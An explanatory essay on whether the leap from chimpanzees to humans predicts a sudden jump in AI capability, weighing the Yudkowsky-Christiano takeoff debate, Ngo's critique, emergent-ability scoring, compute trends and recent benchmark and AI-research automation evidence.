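| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1 | 1 million | 100 million |

A thousand people who share 1 percent of their thinking outdo a hundred million who share nothing, but even if the thousand shared all of it, they would fall far short of a hundred million who share 1 percent. In the larger population, going from no sharing to 1 percent multiplies the total thinking each person can draw on by a million, and going from 1 percent to full sharing multiplies it by only a hundred.

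That reply is a large concession, because a hundredfold gain is still enormous. It also depends on chimpanzees sharing exactly none of their thinking. They do learn from each other, and if they share even a little, the first step shrinks sharply. With sharing of one part in a million, a hundred million chimpanzees would already combine the thinking of 100, so the first step would be ten thousandfold and the second a hundredfold.

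Yudkowsky then asks why, if speech had supplied nearly all the gain from sharing knowledge, printing and the industrial revolution brought returns that seem well above those of speech or writing. Printing alone is a doubtful cause of industry, since China was printing books by the ninth century and industrialized about a thousand years later. But his broader point, that speech did not supply nearly all the gain, still holds. Hanson counts the first humans, farming and industry as three transitions that raised growth rates by similar amounts, although he says he does not know enough about the first to be sure. At least the last two required no new kind of brain. They are evidence that large gains can follow the first threshold, but those gains came from accumulated knowledge and cooperation, so they are poor support for the idea that a better brain would bring another large gain.

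Yudkowsky's last reply is that every gain is one-time in a sense, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, and that it would be odd for new gains to run out at the human level. He accepts that hominins may have crossed thresholds, but doubts that such a young species is 99 percent of the way over one, rather than 10 percent or 0.03 percent. His reason, given in 2021, is that a species that has only just begun to do something collectively probably began when its cleverest members could barely manage it. He thinks that if only the least able tenth of people had ever lived, they might have taken very long to invent science, or never invented it.

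The long delay before farming and science makes the threshold explanation less convincing. People with modern-sized brains lived for nearly 300,000 years without science, so its start probably depended more on accumulated knowledge than on when brains became good enough.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on Ngo's written case, gives a better example of a gain that may still be to come. A mind that makes fewer mistakes at each step could carry out much longer chains of reasoning. At 99 percent accuracy per step, a mind completes a 100-step chain without error 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it does so 90 percent of the time. With 1,000 steps, the first mind would almost never succeed, while the second would succeed about a third of the time. More accurate copying has a similar effect on culture, but this gain would occur within a single mind.

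### Two curves through the same two points

Comparing humans with chimpanzees gives only two data points, and very different curves can pass through both. Suppose chimpanzees have a mental capacity of 1 and humans of 2, which is close to the ratio of their cortical neurons, and suppose population measures power, with chimpanzees at 1 and humans at 30,000. A smooth curve fits both points if power equals capacity with an exponent of 14.87. So does a threshold curve on which power equals capacity up to 1.9, and 15,000 times capacity beyond that.

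| Mental capacity | Smooth curve | Threshold curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (a baboon) | About a millionth | 0.4 |
| 1 (a chimpanzee) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 (a hominin halfway between) | About 400 | 1.5 |
| 2 (a human) | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 2.2 (slightly above a human) | About 124,000 | 33,000 |
| 4 (twice a human) | 900 million | 60,000 |

The two curves agree only for humans and chimpanzees. Raising capacity a tenth above the human level quadruples power on the smooth curve and increases it by a tenth on the threshold curve. A curve with a second threshold at 2.1 would fit the same two points, so the comparison alone can't establish how power grows above the human level. The rows below that level are easier to check.

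A chimpanzee has about 7.4 billion cortical neurons and a baboon about 2.9 billion. That ratio, 2.6, is larger than the ratio between humans and chimpanzees. The two animals share parts of Africa and eat much of the same fruit. On the smooth curve, chimpanzees should have several hundred thousand times as much power as baboons, but baboons are more widespread, and chimpanzees do not decide whether baboons survive.

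At Ngogo in Uganda, the number of red colobus monkeys fell by nearly 90 percent between 1975 and 2007, mainly because chimpanzees hunted them, according to researchers. But any efficient predator can do this to its prey. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post by a self-described non-expert, notes that lions and leopards live alongside chimpanzees and sometimes kill them. Its writer knows of no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in an area controls it.

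This counts strongly against a curve that is equally steep everywhere. A curve that is almost flat up to the chimpanzee and steep afterwards would pass the test but be hard to distinguish from a threshold. The threshold might also lie outside the mind. One reader of the post suggests that intelligence becomes much more useful once an animal can make better weapons than the ones other animals grow, and another thinks the bow and arrow was enough.

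A hominin with a brain halfway between a chimpanzee's and a human's was almost certainly not 400 times as numerous as today's chimpanzees. That would have meant a population of about 80 million, and even 12,000 years ago there were at most about 10 million people. *Homo erectus* did spread from Africa as far as Java, which no other ape has done, so its reach was somewhere between a chimpanzee's and ours.

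It is uncertain how much power *Homo erectus* had over other species. In 2020 Søren Faurby and colleagues reported that large carnivores in East Africa died out faster as hominin brains grew. But in 2018 Tyler Faith and colleagues found that Africa's largest plant-eaters began to decline about 4.6 million years ago, long before *Homo erectus*, and attributed the decline to spreading grassland. Intermediate hominins probably had somewhat more power than apes, but far less than the smooth curve predicts. A threshold that changed everything at once also fits poorly, because the sequence of steps hominins used to make stone tools lengthened gradually.

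Both curves make power depend on mental capacity alone, so both predict that human groups should be about equally powerful. But at the battle of Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army lost about 50 men and killed roughly 12,000. Both sides had the same kind of brain, but the British and Egyptian army had machine guns, modern rifles and gunboats. A curve based on mental capacity alone cannot explain a difference like that, or the difference between people today and people 100,000 years ago.

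Children from any human society, however, can grow up in another and learn its language, mathematics and machines, while chimpanzees raised in human homes cannot. The human brain is therefore necessary for taking part in cumulative culture, as Yudkowsky's argument about joint dependence requires, and every living human population is able to take part. A slightly less capable hominin might have learned half of what a child does, or almost none of it, but no such hominin is alive to test.

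## Whether AI should be expected to make the same kind of jump

Companies build AI systems in series, each somewhat better than the last, and researchers can test these systems, unlike extinct hominins. If power jumps at some point as minds improve, the jump could show up in such a series. Yudkowsky expects a jump. His main opponent on this question has been Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI when he first set out his objection.

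### Christiano's objection

Christiano agrees that humans became far more capable than chimpanzees in a short time by evolutionary standards. In a 2018 essay on AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from useful to world-changing, he argues that this is weak evidence about AI. His reason is that chimpanzees did not evolve under pressure to invent technology, do science or accumulate culture, which are the abilities that gave humans their power. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could therefore go unused for millions of years.

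He names two limits on natural selection. It cannot favor skills for their value to an animal's distant descendants. It also acts on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation, even when the group gains a great deal. He argues that abilities favored by natural selection should improve smoothly, while those it has not favored can improve abruptly once it starts to favor them.

Unlike evolution, AI developers want useful systems all along, so if a simple change would make a system ten times as useful, somebody will probably have made it already. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, sales rise from almost nothing to millions with the same products, but a company that cared about profit would have opened one sooner.

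Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be very fast by ordinary standards. World output now doubles about every 25 years, but he predicts that it will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. To see what this requires, suppose human output stays at 100 and AI output, tiny at first, grows by a fixed factor each year.

| Yearly growth of AI output | Total output when the first one-year doubling begins | Total output four years before that | Takeoff by Christiano's definition |
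|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 300 | 105 | Slow |
| 3 times | 200 | 101 | On the boundary |
| 5 times | 133 | 100 | Fast |

In a later comment, *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano also put the boundary between slow and fast takeoff at about threefold growth. He raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent, but mostly for cases near the boundary. He gave less than a 10 percent chance to the kind of sudden leap Yudkowsky has in mind.

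### Ngo's critique

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo splits the objection into two claims. The first is that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, which he thinks is 50 percent likely. The second is that people will keep finding every simple but powerful change to their AI systems, which he thinks is 30 percent likely. If the claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 15 percent, though he calls his numbers very rough.

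He thinks chimpanzees have fairly good general mental and social skills but seriously lack cultural skills, such as language, imitation and teaching. He considers three explanations.

| Why other animals lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's probability | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| The skills are not very useful until general and social skills are near the human level | 40% | Sudden gains are more likely |
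| The skills would be useful, but natural selection does not favour them directly | 45% | Christiano's objection holds |
| The skills are too complex to evolve without better general and social skills | 15% | Sudden gains are more likely |

Ngo supports the usefulness explanation with Lewis and Laland's work on copying and the possibility that culture is more useful in larger groups. For the complexity explanation, he points to how well human infants learn language, which may have required general abilities that chimpanzees lack. If so, an AI system could also pick up important skills quickly once it had the right foundations.

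The explanation that favours Christiano rests on a difficulty that also applies to the origin of language. A skill that needs a partner does little for its first carrier, and a listener has to trust the speaker. Ngo doubts that these obstacles were enough to stop every other species, because animals have evolved to help each other despite similar ones, often by helping relatives first. A comment under his post argues that if evolution merely overlooked culture, many species should be able to benefit from a primitive form of it without bigger brains or better social skills. Ngo still finds it plausible that a few thousand years of selective breeding could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

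The biological evidence is mixed too. Boyd and Richerson point out that an accurate copier gains little while copiers are rare, which supports Christiano because it shows how selection could miss a very useful ability. Apes raised by people level off early even though they have plenty of culture to learn from, which supports the other two explanations.

Even if evolution did miss something simple, AI researchers might too. Ngo gives the example of neural networks, the type of program behind most modern AI, which researchers neglected after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted that it could transform chimpanzees.

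Ngo thinks AI differs from most technologies in ways that make such oversights more likely or more serious:

- **Computing power keeps growing.** If a good idea multiplies the value of computing power, a late discovery produces a bigger jump. An idea that doubles the output of each computer adds 1 unit when there is one computer and 100 units when there are a hundred.
- **Nobody designs the details.** A training program adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the network, and researchers understand little of the result, so they can easily miss what matters.
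- **Developers cannot always specify what they want.** They may train a system on tasks that are easy to score and hope that other skills follow, much as human ancestors gained mathematics from selection for other things.

On the other side, Ngo notes that developers can take hints from the human example. People can also fill in for whatever an AI system lacks, so a system with uneven abilities can be valuable, whereas an animal must manage everything itself. He ended up only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff.

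### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky answered the 2018 essay in written conversations in 2021. He grants that generality should develop somewhat differently when people aim for it, but he thinks what evolution selected for matters less than what it happened to produce. A fairly small number of genetic changes to an ape produced a mind that could handle many new fields at once. He concludes that designs exist in which a small change has that effect, and that AI developers could stumble on one too.

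Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that a system with most of the necessary technology must have a good share of the final impact. For example, no earlier cryptocurrency had 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Christiano replies that most technologies, including computers, aeroplanes and chess programs, improved gradually, and that even nuclear weapons, the most extreme case he could find, were less abrupt than the jump Yudkowsky expects from AI.

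Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether investors would recognize the value of general intelligence early. Yudkowsky imagined an investor trying to breed faster cheetahs. This investor would copy falcons and ignore humans, because humans were slower than cheetahs until they built machines, and by then they already dominated the planet. He suggested that investors might similarly overlook the line of research that leads to general intelligence until very late. Christiano answered that the comparison leaves out research itself, since a mediocre general AI could be very valuable as an assistant to robot designers long before it worked well as a robot.

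Alexander tried to put human evolution and AI on one timescale. The seven million years since humans split from chimpanzees are 1.4 percent of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, when most major animal groups appeared. The same share of AI's roughly 70-year history is one year. If AI went from chimpanzee level to human level in a year, world output would not have time to double over four years in between. Alexander calls this comparison very forced, and he concluded from the debate that the chimpanzee example deserves little weight.

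Yudkowsky's point that small changes can have very large effects does not refute Christiano, who agrees that this can happen with abilities nobody has been trying to improve. The main question is whether AI still has any such abilities when thousands of well-funded researchers are looking for improvements.

### Computing power, neurons and steady gains

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At the fivefold rate, computing power grows 3.4-fold, the ratio of human to chimpanzee brain size, in about nine months (ln 3.4 / ln 5 = 0.76 years). It has therefore grown by that factor about 20 times since 2010. If a 3.4-fold increase in computing power did what a 3.4-fold increase in brain size supposedly did, AI would have far surpassed humans years ago.

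A neuron count is the number of neurons in a brain, whereas training compute is the number of calculations a computer performs while a model learns, so it depends on both the size of the model and the amount of material it learns from. The nearest counterpart to a synapse is a parameter, one of the adjustable numbers in the network.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers use extra computing power best when they increase parameters and training text in equal proportion. A model with 3.4 times as many parameters then needs 3.4 times as much text and 11.6 times as much computing power, which takes about 18 months if computing power grows fivefold a year. Even this comparison with brains is loose, because evolution has already shaped a child's brain before the child starts learning, while training has to do some of what evolution did.

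Neuron counts would not reliably predict when a jump would occur. Alexander writes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, but that only the second step was dramatic. Cortical neurons increased 4.4-fold in the first step and 2.2-fold in the second, so the smaller increase accompanied the far larger change in power.

AI progress has been fairly steady when researchers average over many skills. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number.

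| Leading model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, finds that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. The last two rows of the table imply about 16 points a year. Progress therefore sped up once and has been steady since, which fits Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's. But the index averages many tests, so it hardly moves when one skill improves suddenly, and nobody knows how many index points correspond to a given gain in power.

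Scores on individual benchmarks have risen much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that the best leading model scored 0.5 percent around the benchmark's release in March. It later reported 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra in September. Over the same months, the Epoch index stayed close to its trend. The foundation designs its puzzles to be easy for people and hard for current models, so scores start near zero and have a lot of room to rise.

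### Whether sudden gains come from the models or the scoring

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed dozens of tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these emergent abilities. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that most of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. A test might, for example, give credit for a ten-digit answer only if every digit is right.

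| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

An AI model's skill can improve steadily while its test score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. When they gave partial credit for the same answers, the jumps mostly disappeared.

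Scoring may not explain every sudden improvement in AI models. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that even with smoother scoring, models stayed at chance on some tasks until their general error at predicting text fell below a certain level, and then improved.

All-or-nothing scoring can also measure real usefulness, since a program with one wrong line may not run. If usefulness depends on getting everything right, steady progress in the underlying skill can produce a sudden gain in usefulness. Schaeffer's result makes such gains easier to predict, because researchers can track the underlying skill, but the gains could still be harmful.

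The newest dispute of this kind concerns the software around the model, which feeds it information and manages its memory. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own memory features. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (The Next Web, 2026) discusses the difference. The standard score is fairer for comparing models, and it still rose from almost nothing within six months. The other 37 points came from better tools around the same model, much as people gained power from better tools without better brains.

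### What exact copying changes

If humans pulled ahead because they copied skills accurately enough for knowledge to build up, AI systems have already made much of that gain. A developer can copy a trained model perfectly, so a skill it has learned need not be lost. Language models also learn from a vast body of human writing, so they start with much of what human culture took thousands of generations to accumulate.

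*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues against expecting AI to repeat the human jump. The "sharp left turn" in its title is a sudden leap in an AI's abilities. In most animals, what each generation learns is lost at death, and only slow genetic change carries over. Humans found a way to preserve learning across generations. AI training never had this problem, so there is no similar obstacle whose removal would cause rapid progress.

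*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* questions this history. Human ancestors probably already passed on as much learning as was worth the effort, and the larger change may have come when ideas began to spread between brains faster than they died out. Culture then became a search for better ideas that many people took part in and that continued after they died. AI might still cross a similar threshold if systems become able to improve on each other's discoveries without people.

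Exact copying also removes the limit on sharing knowledge that Yudkowsky thinks holds people back. If one copy of a model spends a year mastering a field, a million others can have the skill the next day. But this works only by replacing the others with the copy that learned the field. Two copies that have learned different things can't simply combine their knowledge, and models with different designs still have to teach each other through text or examples.

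If culture explains the gap between humans and chimpanzees, there is less reason to expect AI to make the same jump, though it could still make a different one. Models' progress may be gradual while they are learning what humans have already worked out. Their own contributions will matter more once they run out of human knowledge to learn, and Ngo expected in 2020 that language models would soon run short of text to learn from.

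### Which predictions have held

The two sides agree on much of what should happen before any jump, so few of their forecasts differ. An early test came in the 2021 conversations, when Yudkowsky presented EfficientZero, a new program that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play, as a possible refutation of Christiano. An outside estimate then suggested that, after two years of work by the field, it needed about a quarter as much practice as its best-known predecessor. Yudkowsky conceded that a gain of this size did not challenge Christiano's view.

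Yudkowsky made the better forecast about mathematics. By early 2022, Christiano had given an AI about an 8 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky had given it at least 16 percent. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-level scores. Because Yudkowsky had thought this result at least twice as likely, it is modest evidence for his view.

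Christiano also underestimated how fast some products would grow. He suggested that OpenAI's coding assistant might start below $10 million a year and double annually, which would give at most $160 million by 2025. Anthropic said its assistant, Claude Code, reached annualized revenue of $1 billion within six months of its general release that year. Yudkowsky had said he would not be surprised by either stagnation or a leap, so he deserves little credit for predicting this growth.

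Christiano's prediction about investment has been closer than Yudkowsky's. He expected spending on AI to reach hundreds of billions of dollars and eventually trillions while the technology was still improving in steps. Yudkowsky said his own view came close to ruling this out. Four technology companies plan $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, much of it for AI (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*).

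Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on its usual path until shortly before AI transformed everything, and so far it has. This doesn't contradict Christiano, because the four-year doubling he expects is still in the future. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, 2026, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*). This slightly more than threefold growth is near the boundary between slow and fast in the simple model above. But one company's revenue is a crude measure of AI output, and $20 billion is less than 0.02 percent of the world economy.

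The automation of AI research may be the most informative test. Christiano expected AI to take over this work gradually, with mediocre systems helping before excellent ones arrived. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Humans still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the figure. Partial automation has come before full automation, as Christiano predicted, but if the reported share is even roughly right, the intermediate stage could be short.
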